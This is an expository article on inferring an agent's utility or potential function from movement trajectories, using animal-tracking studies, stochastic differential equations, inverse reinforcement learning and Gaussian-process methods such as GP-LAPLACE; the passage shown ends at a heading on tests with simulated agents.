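# Inferring an agent's utility or potential function from its trajectories

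## The problem of reading an objective from movement

A trajectory is a record of where an agent was and when. Inferring a utility or potential function from trajectories means working back from that record to the agent's objective, expressed as a number for each place, high where the agent wants to be and low where it does not. The agent may be an animal, a motorist or a robot. Ecologists, economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have worked on versions of this problem, and they model the agent in two ways. In one, the agent moves like a particle pushed by a force. In the other, it plans ahead, and the inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

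Suppose an animal in dry savanna wears a GPS collar that records its position once an hour. After two weeks the collar holds about 340 positions, or fixes. Plotted on a blank map, they form loops, because the animal keeps leaving the same spot and returning half a day or a day later. The spot is a waterhole, but the observer does not know this. The problem is whether the observer can tell from the fixes alone that something there attracts the animal, and how strongly it does so compared with the grazing and shade elsewhere.

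A lion and a buffalo could leave similar tracks around a waterhole for different reasons. The buffalo comes to drink, while the lion may come to drink or because its prey does. *Learning from lions* (Cobb, Markham and Roberts, 2017) used 200 location fixes from one lion in southern Zimbabwe, covering 11 days and 16 hours, and withheld the waterholes' positions from its model to test whether the model could locate them. *Running on empty* (2018) used 361 hourly fixes from a female buffalo in Kruger National Park. Buffalo need to drink because their forage doesn't contain enough water, and a model with a bodily "recharge" signal tied to the nearness of surface water predicted her track better than simpler models did.

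The forward problem is to predict movement from a known objective, such as where an animal will walk given where water lies and how much the animal values it. An astronomer who computes an orbit from a known force is solving a forward problem, and so is an engineer who programs a robot to maximise a known score. The inverse problem is to infer the objective from the movement. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) explains that the analyst knows the reward in the forward problem, but in the inverse problem has a log of behaviour with no rewards in it. Ecologists had mostly worked on the forward problem, for example by testing whether lions head for known waterholes. They also drew density maps, which show where an animal is likely to be but not what brought it there.

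A complete model of an agent, including its objective, determines its trajectory, or at least the probability of each possible trajectory. But different objectives can produce the same trajectory, so there may be many answers when we try to infer the objective from the trajectory.

### Slopes, sources and sinks

In symbols, the trajectory of the collared animal is a list of timestamped positions:

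ζ = {(**x**₁, t₁), (**x**₂, t₂), …, (**x**ₙ, tₙ)}

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a trajectory usually includes the agent's actions as well as its states. A tracking collar doesn't record actions, so the analyst has to infer them from the change between one recorded position and the next.

Cobb and colleagues assume that the agent tries to maximize a utility or potential function φ(**x**, t), which assigns a number to each place and time. One can picture φ as the height of a landscape with the waterhole on a hilltop. Three operations from vector calculus describe such a surface.

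The gradient is an arrow at each point that shows the steepest way uphill, and its length gives the steepness:

∇φ = (∂φ/∂x, ∂φ/∂y)

The divergence applies to any field of arrows **V** and measures how much more flows out of a small patch than flows in. It is negative where arrows run together:

∇·**V** = ∂Vₓ/∂x + ∂Vᵧ/∂y

The Laplacian is the divergence of the gradient. It is negative where a point stands higher than the average of its near surroundings, as a hilltop does:

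∇²φ = ∇·(∇φ) = ∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y²

One example is a bell-shaped hill, φ = exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the waterhole in kilometres. The gradient arrows all point towards the waterhole. Their length is zero at the waterhole, greatest one kilometre out, and almost zero by three kilometres. The Laplacian is (r² − 2)·exp(−r²/2), which rises from −2 at the waterhole to zero at about 1.4 kilometres.

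An attractor is a place the inferred arrows point towards, and a repeller is a place they point away from. Cobb and colleagues look for attractors where the Laplacian is negative (sinks) and for repellers where it is positive (sources). But the sign of the Laplacian can mislead. On the bell-shaped hill, it is positive beyond 1.4 kilometres, although nothing there repels the animal and all the arrows still lead to the water.

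A second problem is that an animal that only climbs a fixed φ will reach a peak and stay there, whereas the animal in the example keeps leaving. This is one reason to let φ change with time. *Three months journeying of a Hawaiian monk seal* (Brillinger, Stewart and Littnan, 2008) describes the same pattern in a young female seal that kept returning to the area around one headland on Molokai between what looked like four foraging trips of roughly 8 to 16 days each. The paper gives her potential function two points of attraction, each active for its own stretch of time.

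### The same animal as a planner

Describing movement as planning requires different terms, which can be introduced with a strip of ground divided into three cells. The waterhole is in the right-hand cell, and each hour the animal can step left, step right or stay.

A Markov decision process models choice over time and has five parts. The *states* are the situations the agent can be in, here the three cells. The *actions* are the moves it can make. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action; a step to the right succeeds with probability 1 on firm ground, but might succeed with probability only 0.8 in deep mud. The *reward* is what the agent gains immediately from being in a state or taking an action there. In this example, an hour at the waterhole gives a reward of 1 and an hour anywhere else gives 0. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and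 1, here 0.9, by which a reward's value is multiplied for each hour the animal must wait for it.

The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards. For an agent that chooses as well as possible, value obeys Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, p the transition probability and s′ the next state. An animal that stays at the waterhole forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10. If it starts one step away, it receives the same rewards an hour later, so they are worth 9. From two steps away, they are worth 8.1.

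| | Far cell | Middle cell | Waterhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for an hour there | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Best action | step right | step right | stay |

The reward is the same in the first two cells, so it gives the animal no local reason to prefer one to the other, but the value rises all the way to the water. Anyone who claims to have recovered "what the animal wants" from its track therefore has to say whether they mean the reward or the value.

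A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The bottom row of the table is a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that the best policy generally has this form. Real behaviour varies more. Econometricians explain the difference by assuming that the agent knows things about its situation that the observer cannot see, so a deterministic choice looks random to the observer. Any assumed rule of this kind, which links reward to behaviour, is a behaviour model, and every planning method needs one.

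A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, including those it never enters. An observer almost never has a complete policy, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that recorded demonstrations are far easier to obtain than one. Two weeks of an animal's location fixes, for example, don't show how it would move through ground it did not visit.

On this strip, too, the animal would walk to the water and never leave. The modeller can make it come and go by adding thirst to the state, which turns three states into six (each cell, thirsty or not), and giving the reward only when a thirsty animal reaches the water.

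### Three things called a potential

The word "potential" has three meanings in this literature, and two of them differ only by a minus sign.

In physics, "potential" means potential energy. The force is minus its gradient, so a ball rolls downhill. Brillinger and his co-authors follow this convention in the monk seal study, where the force on the seal comes from −∇H and a place that attracts the seal is a low point of H.

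The utility surface φ has the opposite sign to H (φ = −H), so the agent moves towards high φ, the push is +∇φ, and the waterhole is a peak. The letter used for a surface does not show which convention a paper follows. Brillinger, Preisler and Wisdom (2011), in *Modelling particles moving in a potential field with pairwise interactions*, write U for a surface that their elk descend, while Nakano (2026), in *An inverse-stochastic-control Galerkin estimator for drift potentials*, writes U for one that a buffalo climbs. In both conventions only slopes matter, so raising the whole surface by a constant does not change the movement.

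The third meaning comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers often call a shaping function h a potential, although it exerts no force on the agent. The function attaches a number to each state, and the designer adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole path these additions cancel, except for −h at the starting state, which no later action can alter, so the best policy stays the same. On the strip, let h be 2 in the middle cell and 0 in the others. Entering the middle cell from the left now adds 1.8 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 2. The three values become 8.1, 7 and 10. The middle value is now the lowest, but the animal still does best to step right from both dry cells. Shaping matters to the inverse problem because it produces different rewards that no observer could tell apart from optimal behaviour alone.

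### Where the question arose

Control engineers were the first to pose the problem precisely. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman started from a control law, the rule that turns a machine's measured state into a command, and asked for all the performance indices, or scoring formulas, that this law would optimise. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. He took the whole law as known, so he did not have to work from a noisy record.

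In econometrics, the reference point is John Rust's 1987 work on dynamic discrete choice, meaning repeated choices among a few options in which each choice affects what comes later. Economists want to know the preferences behind such choices so they can predict responses to untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been so high for so long that past variation is little help in predicting the effect of a cut. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated their behaviour under others.

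Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 1998. He and Andrew Ng followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gives two motives: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations, and learning what reward a "natural system" is optimising. The second is the waterhole problem. Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Researchers have since applied the method at much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They know of no larger published application.

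Economists and machine-learning researchers took a long time to notice how similar their models were. Kang proves that a standard version of the econometric model and a standard version of inverse reinforcement learning, once their conventions match, assign the same probability to every trajectory, so no amount of recorded behaviour could distinguish them.

Statisticians developed the work on animal tracks separately. From about 2001, David Brillinger, a statistician at Berkeley, and co-workers fitted potential functions to the movements of elk. Preisler, Ager and colleagues (2004), in *Modeling animal movements using stochastic differential equations*, did this for 216 radio-collared females in an experimental forest in Oregon, describing their daily movements as attraction to, or repulsion from, features such as roads and grassland. Brillinger (2007), in *Learning a Potential Function From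 a Trajectory*, reduced the estimation to least squares, the ordinary method of fitting a line to points. The 2011 elk study added a second potential that depends on the distances between animals, so that researchers could test whether an elk was responding to the ground or to other elk. The purpose was often practical. For example, only about 1,300 Hawaiian monk seals remained when Brillinger, Stewart and Littnan wrote, and conservation managers needed to know where the young ones went to feed.

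### Force and planning

An observer who takes the force strategy assumes that an agent's movement at any moment reveals the slope of φ at its location. The observer estimates the agent's velocity or acceleration from the location fixes, treats these estimates as samples of the gradient, and fills in the field between them. The first-order assumption equates velocity with the gradient, while the second-order, or Newtonian, assumption equates acceleration with it, setting the agent's mass to one. The method requires little data beyond the track, and the agent needs no foresight because it responds only to the local gradient.

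The planning strategy assumes that the agent chooses its movements because of where they lead. The analyst specifies the states, actions and transition probabilities, chooses a behaviour model, and searches for a reward that would make the recorded actions optimal, or at least likely. This requires more knowledge of the agent's surroundings and more computation, since the search generally involves solving the forward problem repeatedly for different candidate rewards.

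Suppose a river lies between the animal and the waterhole, with a ford some way to the north. The animal walks north, crosses, and turns back towards the water. The force strategy has to represent the northward leg as a slope in φ leading to the ford, which may make the ford itself look attractive. A planning model can include the river in its transition probabilities, and then a reward at the waterhole alone explains the detour. But if the analyst's map leaves out the river, the planning method has to explain the detour through the inferred reward, and it makes much the same mistake as the force method.

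A single calculation can also combine the two strategies. Nakano models an animal's path as a drift up the slope of a surface plus random jitter, then shows that the same path solves a planning problem that penalizes effort. The surface is minus the expected future penalty, so it is a kind of value function, not an immediate reward. In the strip example, it corresponds to the row 8.1, 9, 10. Nakano tried the method on 1,725 location fixes collected over 250 days from a buffalo named Pepper. He described the planning problem as a way of representing the data and did not claim that buffalo solve it.

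## Movement as the effect of a force

The force strategy rests on one of two laws of motion. In symbols, the first-order assumption is

d**x**/dt = ∇φ(**x**, t)

and the second-order or Newtonian assumption is

d²**x**/dt² = ∇φ(**x**, t)

A first-order agent moves only while a force acts on it, like a person wading through deep mud. A Newtonian agent keeps its current velocity on flat ground, like a puck on ice, and a slope only changes that velocity.

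Slowing down means opposite things under the two laws. Suppose φ does not change with time. A first-order agent always climbs, because φ rises along its path at the rate |∇φ|², which is never negative, and it slows as it settles at a peak. For a Newtonian agent, ½|**v**|² − φ stays constant along the path, as energy does in physics, so the agent moves fastest where φ is highest. It passes over a peak without stopping and slows down as φ falls.

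### An animal that slows as it nears water

Suppose an animal walks in a straight line towards water at x = 0. It starts x₀ kilometres away and slows as it gets closer, so that its position after t hours is

x(t) = x₀·e^(−t)

Differentiating once gives the velocity, −x₀·e^(−t), which equals −x. Differentiating again gives the acceleration, which equals +x. The animal moves towards the water while its acceleration points away from it, as happens with anything that brakes on approach. For a start one kilometre out, the figures are:

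| Hours | Position (km) | Velocity (km/h) | Acceleration (km/h²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.37 | +0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

If an observer assumes the first-order law, the slope of φ equals the velocity, so dφ/dx = −x and φ = −x²/2. This surface peaks at the water, which makes the water an attractor. If the observer assumes the Newtonian law instead, the slope equals the acceleration, so dφ/dx = +x and φ = +x²/2. The water then lies at the bottom of a valley, which makes it a repeller.

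Both surfaces reproduce every position in the table exactly, so better equipment or more frequent fixes on the same walk would not show which one is right. The Newtonian reading also describes something physically possible, a ball rolled up a mound with just enough speed to reach the summit, so that it slows all the way and never quite arrives.

### Adding friction

Real bodies lose speed when nothing pushes them. The simplest way to include this is a drag proportional to velocity, with a friction coefficient c:

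d**v**/dt = ∇φ − c**v**

The slope is now the acceleration plus c times the velocity. For the slowing animal that comes to x − cx, so dφ/dx = (1 − c)x and φ = (1 − c)x²/2. The inferred preference depends entirely on c:

| Friction c (per hour) | Slope of φ | Slope divided by c | The water is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | – | a repeller |
| 0.5 | 0.5x | x | a weaker repeller |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
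| 2 | −x | −0.5x | an attractor |
| 10 | −9x | −0.9x | an attractor |

At c = 1 the surface is flat and the animal is coasting. A body that starts at 1 km/h, has no force acting on it and loses speed at this rate travels exactly one kilometre before it stops, which happens to be where the water is. The same walk is therefore consistent with the animal loving water, disliking it or being completely indifferent to it, and the walk alone does not determine c.

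The third column of the table shows where the first-order law comes from. As friction grows, the slope divided by c approaches −x, which is what the first-order observer found. Brillinger (2008), in *The 2005 Neyman Lecture*, builds the division into the equation by multiplying the force by the friction coefficient, which he calls β. In terms of φ, his law is

d**v**/dt = β(∇φ − **v**)

On a constant slope, the gap between the agent's velocity and ∇φ shrinks in proportion to e^(−βt), so only 5 per cent of it remains after a time 3/β. If the slope along the agent's path hardly changes over that time, the velocity stays close to ∇φ, and the observer can replace the Newtonian equation with the first-order law **v** = ∇φ.

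Walking animals easily satisfy this condition if friction means physical drag. A buffalo that stops pushing halts within a step or two, so its c is in the thousands per hour. But animals also keep to a heading for their own reasons, which has the same effect in the equation as low friction. A fitted β therefore measures how long an animal persists in its current motion, whatever the cause.

No animal follows a slope exactly, so statisticians add noise. The first-order law becomes

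d**x** = ∇φ dt + σ d**B**

and the Newtonian law with friction becomes

d**x** = **v** dt,  d**v** = β(∇φ − **v**) dt + σ d**B**

Here **B** is Brownian motion, which models random jitter, and σ sets the size of the jitter. Over an interval of length Δ, each coordinate of **B** changes by an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance Δ. An equation of this kind is called a stochastic differential equation, and its dt term, here the push from φ, is called the drift.

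### Which law holds?

The observer cannot tell friction from the slope of φ in the case of the slowing animal, because its velocity is always exactly minus its position. Any amount of extra friction can then pass for a change in the slope. Seeing the animal pass through the same place at different speeds would separate the two. A law of motion has to cover such cases anyway. *Equations of Motion from a Time Series* states that equations of motion must give all possible trajectories, including those from other starting conditions.

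Suppose the same animal is standing still one kilometre from the water. Under the first-order law, it moves towards the water at once and is 0.37 kilometres away after an hour. Under the Newtonian law with no friction, it moves outwards and is 1.54 kilometres away after the same time. At c = 1 it stays where it is. The cases also differ when the animal starts at other speeds. For c below 1, any departure from the one special speed adds a term to the path that grows as e^((1 − c)t) and carries the animal away from the water, while for c above 1 every start leads to the water in the end. One slowing approach could be a coincidence of speed and distance, but a dozen from different distances, all ending at the water, would be hard to explain without attraction.

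An observer might hope to settle the question from where the animal spends its time. That does not work once noise and friction are both present. In their study of a female monk seal, Brillinger and colleagues give the long-run density of positions under the first-order law, for a φ that does not change with time. In terms of φ, it is

π(**x**) = C·exp(2φ(**x**)/σ²)

where C is a constant. Taking logarithms gives φ = (σ²/2)·ln π plus a constant, so a place that the animal occupies ten times as densely as another stands higher by about 1.15σ². Under the Newtonian law with friction and noise, the density also rises exponentially with φ, only with 2β²/σ² as the multiplier. A density map has the same form under either law.

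First-order and second-order agents behave differently over short intervals. On flat ground, a first-order agent's successive steps are independent, whereas an agent with a finite β tends to keep its current velocity. To see this, the observer needs fixes less than about 1/β apart in time. Eisenhauer and Hanks (2019), in *A Lattice and Random Intermediate Point Sampling Design for Animal Movement*, show the problem with wider spacing, using an animal that follows the second-order law with friction β and noise σ and is attracted to a central point with a force of 2α per unit of distance. Widely spaced fixes show little beyond the animal's long-run distribution, in which velocity has variance σ²/(2β) and position has variance σ²/(4αβ). These two variances cannot determine the three unknowns α, β and σ. Doubling β and σ² together, for instance, changes neither variance.

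They propose keeping the number of fixes the same but taking half at regular intervals and the other half at random times, one in each gap. In simulated tracks, and in thinned-out records of guppies and carpenter ants, this schedule gave better parameter estimates than regular sampling and better predictions of the omitted positions.

### Fitting the surface by least squares

Brillinger's method turns the first-order equation into an ordinary regression. Over a short gap Δ between fixes, treat the slope as constant. The equation then becomes

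(**x**ᵢ₊₁ − **x**ᵢ)/Δ ≈ ∇φ(**x**ᵢ) + σ**Z**/√Δ

where **Z** is a pair of independent standard normal draws. The left side is the average velocity between two fixes, which the observer knows.

The next step is to write φ as a weighted sum of chosen functions, φ = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b_K g_K. One of them might be −|**x** − **a**|²/2, whose slope points to a waterhole at **a**, and another might depend on the distance to a road. The slope of φ is then b₁∇g₁ + … + b_K∇g_K, where only the weights are unknown. Each pair of successive fixes gives two equations, one for east–west movement and one for north–south. Least squares finds the weights that minimise the squared differences between the two sides of these equations, with longer gaps between fixes given more influence because noise affects an average velocity less over a longer time. The remaining differences give an estimate of σ.

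Fitting a single surface is simpler than fitting the two components of velocity separately, and the surface's slope gives both components. In his 2007 letter, Brillinger also derived the large-sample distribution of the estimated potential under specific assumptions, which allows error bars on the surface. He noted that the method can be extended to update in real time and to resist outliers.

The Neyman lecture applies the method to a young male monk seal off Molokai. A satellite service supplied 754 positions over three and a half months, but many were suspect, and Brillinger used only 142. His surface was a quadratic function of position plus a term that kept the animal off the island. The fitted surface had a single area of attraction, in the shallow water west of Molokai. To check the fit, he simulated a new track from the fitted equation, sampled it at the times of the real fixes, and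 compared the two tracks by eye. The study of the female seal mentions a stricter version, in which a referee receives the real and simulated tracks and tries to tell which is real. Such comparisons can expose a bad model, but a simulated track can look right even if the animal followed a different law.

The Euler approximation, which treats the slope as constant between fixes, introduces its own error. If the slowing animal from the earlier example has a true slope of −x and its position is fixed once an hour, it covers 63 per cent of the remaining distance between fixes. The estimated slope is therefore −0.63x, which understates the attraction by more than a third. The estimate is −0.95x with fixes every six minutes and −0.32x with fixes every three hours.

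Gloaguen, Etienne and Le Corff (2015), in *Stochastic differential equation based on a multimodal potential to model movement*, compared the Euler method with three alternatives. Their φ was a sum of bell-shaped hills, one for each attractive area. They tested the methods on simulated tracks with frequent, intermediate and sparse fixes, and on the tracks of two French fishing vessels. The Euler method did worse than the others at every sampling rate. One alternative lets the slope vary linearly between fixes, which would give the slowing animal's slope exactly. Nakano avoids the approximation by using the distribution of positions at each time instead of the steps between them. The remaining error comes from averaging over time, and it shrinks with the square of the gap when he uses the trapezoidal rule.

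### Is the movement purely random?

If all the weights b are zero, φ is flat and the track is pure Brownian motion. In their 2011 elk study, Brillinger and colleagues raise the question of whether a single moving particle's motion is Brownian. In the regression, this becomes a standard test of whether adding the potential to the model reduces the squared error by more than chance would.

The test assumes that, apart from the slope, successive steps are independent. If an animal merely tends to keep going the same way, a standard test will find attraction too often. The test can also miss real attraction. Over a gap Δ, the drift moves the animal a distance proportional to Δ, but the noise moves it a distance proportional to √Δ, so in short steps the noise is much larger than the drift. For a constant drift, the best estimate is the total displacement divided by the total time T, with a standard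 error of σ/√T in each direction, which does not depend on the number of fixes. If σ is 1 kilometre per square root of an hour, two weeks of tracking give a standard error of about 0.05 km/h, as large as a steady pull of 0.05 km/h, whether the collar records every hour or every minute.

Frishman and Ronceray (2018), in *Learning force fields from stochastic trajectories*, prove a general limit of this kind. They treat the moving system as a communication channel and show that its capacity bounds the rate at which a Brownian trajectory yields information about the force field. The capacity also measures how fast the trajectory becomes distinguishable from pure Brownian motion. More frequent position fixes help with persistence and reduce the Euler error, but detecting a weak force requires a longer record or more animals.

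### Elk and vehicles

Brillinger and his co-workers studied elk in the Starkey forest in Oregon, where they could deliberately introduce a repeller. The US Forest Service wanted to know whether recreation disturbs the animals. Researchers drove an all-terrain vehicle around the roads of a fenced meadow for five days at a time, followed each time by nine days without it, and tracked eight elk throughout. They recorded each elk's location every two hours when the vehicle was absent and about every five minutes when it was present, and they recorded the vehicle's location every second.

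For the quiet days, Brillinger reports a fit in which the drift could be any smooth function of position. Its arrows ran along the fence and towards the centre of the pasture. An earlier paper, Brillinger, Preisler and Ager (2002), in *Employing stochastic differential equations to model wildlife motion*, had estimated the elks' drift and the variance of their movements without assuming a formula for either, and discussed how to add influences other than place and time. The vehicle was such an influence. The model for the disturbed days adds a second drift term, which depends only on the distance between the elk and the vehicle's position a few minutes earlier:

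d**x** = **μ**(**x**) dt + **ν**(|**x**(t) − **y**(t − τ)|) dt + σ d**B**

Here **μ** is the drift due to place, **ν** the drift due to the vehicle, **y** the vehicle's position and τ the delay. The researchers tried delays of 0, 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Elk moved faster when the vehicle was near, and the effect was visible out to about 1.5 kilometres. Dropping **μ** from the model barely changed the estimate of **ν**, which suggests that the extra speed did not come from the places where the vehicle drove.

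Preisler, Ager and Wisdom (2013), in *Analyzing animal movement patterns using potential functions*, used a potential surface throughout a larger analysis of experiments at Starkey. They found that elk avoided all-terrain vehicles up to one kilometre away, mountain bikers up to 500 metres, and hikers and horse riders up to 200 metres. The earlier study found a longer distance for vehicles, but it measured speed, and an animal may speed up before it turns away.

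In these experiments, the researchers chose when the vehicle came and went, so they could compare the same animals in the same meadow with and without it. Most tracking studies don't allow this comparison, so someone who infers a repeller from a track alone has to rely on the law of motion to interpret a change in speed.

### Carpenter ants and speed without direction

In a first-order model, the slope of φ must account for both an agent's direction and its speed, so a steep slope means fast movement in one direction. In a busy corridor, people walk fast in both directions, so their average velocity is close to zero and the fitted surface is nearly flat. The model then treats the fast movement as noise, and if σ is the same everywhere, it cannot distinguish the corridor from a waiting room.

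Russell, Hanks and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem with a nest of black carpenter ants in *A Spatially-Varying Stochastic Differential Equation Model for Animal Movement*. The nest was a row of four chambers, 65 by 160 millimetres in all, with the queen mostly at one end and an exit to food and water at the other. Cameras filmed it in infrared light for an hour. For each of the 32 tagged ants that entered the exit chamber during that hour, an observer marked the ant's position by hand at every second, which yielded 106,767 positions inside the nest. The ants moved faster in the two middle chambers, which they seemed to use mainly as corridors.

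The team gave their model a second surface, M, which they call motility. It multiplies the speed of movement at each place without favouring any direction. In terms of φ, and leaving out a small error in the recorded positions, the model is

d**v** = β(∇φ − **v**) dt + σ d**B**,  d**x** = M(**x**)·**v** dt

An ant covers twice as much ground where M is 2 as where M is 1, regardless of direction. The team built each surface from 560 smooth pieces, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pieces, and added a separate term to φ for repulsion from the walls. They used Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. One run took about six days on a single processor core.

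The motility surface was high in the middle chambers and low in the doorways between them. The low doorway values may be an artefact, because the team filled in positions along straight lines when an ant in a doorway was out of every camera's view. The potential surface mainly showed a tendency to move away from the side walls, as ants do when they turn on reaching a wall. The estimate of β was 0.87, where 1 would mean no persistence from one second to the next, so velocity persisted only weakly. Before fitting the model, the team had found a much stronger correlation of 0.81 between successive velocities in one ant, but they had not accounted for the ant's location.

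To see what each surface contributed, the team predicted every ant's position one second ahead with three versions of the model:

| Model | Mean error of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Potential and motility | 0.09 mm |
| Motility only | 0.11 mm |
| Potential only | 0.64 mm |

Removing the potential raised the error by 0.02 millimetres, while removing motility raised it by 0.55 millimetres. For these ants, knowing how fast they moved in each part of the nest reduced the error far more than knowing where they were drawn.

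The ratio may be misleading for three reasons. Attraction shows in the direction an animal takes over many steps, so predicting one second ahead is a poor test of it. The team also tested the predictions on the same positions they had used to fit the model. Finally, the potential-only version sets M to 1 everywhere in a model that already fixes σ at 1. Unless the team let σ vary for that comparison, this version could not match even the ants' average speed, and part of the 0.64 millimetres comes from that mismatch rather than from differences between chambers. Even so, the study shows a real weakness of fitting a potential alone, because the places where animals move fast are not necessarily the places that attract them.

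### The missing zero and the missing scale

Only the slopes of a fitted surface affect movement, so its height has no natural zero. Russell and his co-authors chose one by requiring the coefficients of the 560 pieces to sum to zero. An observer can tell from the surface that one chamber is higher than another, but not whether an ant likes or dislikes either in absolute terms.

Their model also leaves the scale undetermined. If M is doubled everywhere and φ, σ and the velocity variable **v** are halved, the product M**v** stays the same, so every ant follows the same path with the same probability. Russell and colleagues fixed σ at 1 to select one of these equivalent versions, and they warn that this limits how far the size of either surface can be interpreted. Rescaling preserves ratios, so a slope three times as steep as another stays three times as steep.

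Simpler models have the same problem, but their conventions make it harder to see. The first-order law sets the slope of φ equal to velocity, so it measures preference in units of speed. If an animal wanted water twice as much but were twice as reluctant to move, its track would be the same. The fitted surface can rank places for one animal and compare the differences between them, but it cannot show that a fast-moving buffalo cares more about water than a slow one does. A record of positions without times determines only the ratio φ/σ², so a strong attraction with a lot of noise looks the same as a weak attraction with little noise.

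When φ changes with time, its zero is undetermined separately at each moment. Nakano points out that adding any function of time alone to the surface leaves the drift unchanged. If the fitted surface rises more steeply from grass to water at noon than at dawn, the observer can conclude that the advantage of water over grass has grown, but cannot tell from the track whether the water has become more valuable to the animal or the grass less so.

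## Finding attractors in animal tracks

Brillinger's regression requires the analyst to choose the pieces of φ in advance, and a few simple pieces may be too inflexible to reveal a previously unknown attractor. In their study of a lion, Cobb and colleagues used a more flexible fit that can place attractors anywhere and let them appear and disappear over time. *Identifying Sources and Sinks in the Presence of Multiple Agents* (Cobb and Markham, 2018) sets out a fuller version, called GP-LAPLACE.

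The method fits a smooth curve to each track and computes accelerations from the curve. It then fits a smooth field to the accelerations and looks for places where the field converges. Both fits use Gaussian processes, which give a margin of error with each estimate.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves or surfaces. It assigns a random value to every time or place, and any finite set of those values has a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies it with a mean, which is zero here because the data are centred beforehand, and a covariance function or kernel, which says how closely the values at two points go together. GP-LAPLACE uses the squared exponential kernel, which for two times t and t′ is

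k(t, t′) = h²·exp(−(t − t′)²/(2λ²))

The number h sets the typical size of the values. The length scale λ sets how far apart two times must be for their values to be nearly uncorrelated.

Suppose h is 1 kilometre and λ is 2 hours, and a single exact fix puts an animal 1 kilometre east of its average position at noon. The best estimate for 2 p.m. is 0.61 kilometres east, with a standard deviation of 0.80 kilometres. By 6 p.m. the estimate is within about 10 metres of the average and the standard deviation is 1.00 kilometres, the same as with no fix.

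With many fixes **y**, each with measurement error of variance s², the estimate at any time has

mean = **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**y**

variance = h² − **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**k**

Here K contains the covariances between the fixes, **k** contains the covariances between each fix and the time of interest, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the fixes. The fixes **y** do not appear in the variance, so once h, λ and s are set, the margin of error depends on when the fixes occurred and not on their values. Analysts usually choose the values of h, λ and s that make the recorded data most probable.

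Choosing a kernel also means choosing a model of movement. Torney, Morales and Husmeier (2021), in *A hierarchical machine learning framework*, explain that familiar random-walk models are Gaussian processes with particular kernels. An exponential kernel, for example, describes a random walker that keeps drifting back towards an average position. The squared exponential kernel produces infinitely differentiable curves. Tracks with Brownian jitter are rougher. Under the noisy first-order law, an agent has no definite velocity at any instant, and under the noisy Newtonian law, it has a velocity but no definite acceleration. If real animals move with jitter of this kind, the acceleration that the method estimates from a track depends partly on λ.

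### From tracks to a field

GP-LAPLACE starts by fitting a Gaussian process to each animal's track, modelling the east–west and north–south positions as separate functions of time. The location fixes need not be evenly spaced in time or recorded at the same times for different animals.

The derivative of a Gaussian process is another Gaussian process, because differentiation is a linear operation. To estimate an acceleration, the analyst replaces **k** in the formula for the mean with its second derivative in time. A similar change to the variance formula gives the estimate's margin of error.

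The method then makes the Newtonian assumption and treats each acceleration as a sample of ∇φ at the place and time where it occurred. A second Gaussian process interpolates the field **V** between the samples. Its inputs are x, y and t, each with its own length scale, and it pools the samples from all the animals, which assumes that they share the same φ. It fits the two components of **V** independently, so the result need not be the gradient of any φ.

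Differentiating this second process gives the divergence of **V**, which under the Newtonian assumption is the Laplacian of φ. Attractors are again the places where the divergence is negative. An early passage in the 2018 paper describes positive values as attractive, but in its model and figures the negative values are attractive.

### Scoring each place

A strongly negative Laplacian may be unreliable if its margin of error is large. GP-LAPLACE therefore scores each place and time by how much the data have changed the estimate there. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another and is unrelated to the divergence of a vector field.

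Before any data, the Laplacian at each point has mean zero and a variance σ₀² that follows from the kernel. After the fit it has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁². The KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is

D = ½·[σ₀²/σ₁² + μ₁²/σ₁² − 1 + 2 ln(σ₁/σ₀)]

The 2018 paper omits the 2 from the last term, which overstates the score wherever the data have narrowed the estimate. Multiplying D by the sign of μ₁ gives the signed score, which is negative for an attractor and positive for a repeller.

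Cobb and Markham read a large score as a sign of an influential feature. But D also grows when the estimate merely becomes more precise. Take three places where the prior standard deviation σ₀ is 1:

| Place | Mean μ₁ | Standard deviation σ₁ | μ₁/σ₁ | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many fixes, almost flat | −0.01 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −47.2 |
| Few fixes, likely attractor | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | −2.8 |
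| No fixes nearby | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first place scores almost 17 times as high as the second, although the data at the first place are compatible with no attraction. The variance depends only on where and when the fixes occurred, so this part of the score records where the animal has been. Swapping the two distributions in the formula narrows the gap to 1.8 against 0.8, but the first place still scores higher.

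The fourth column gives a simpler measure. Berlinghieri, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Processes at the Helm(holtz)*, used it to look for locations where ocean currents converge or spread apart. They suggested treating an absolute value above 1 as a possible detection, and only the second location in the table meets that threshold.

### Tests on simulated agents

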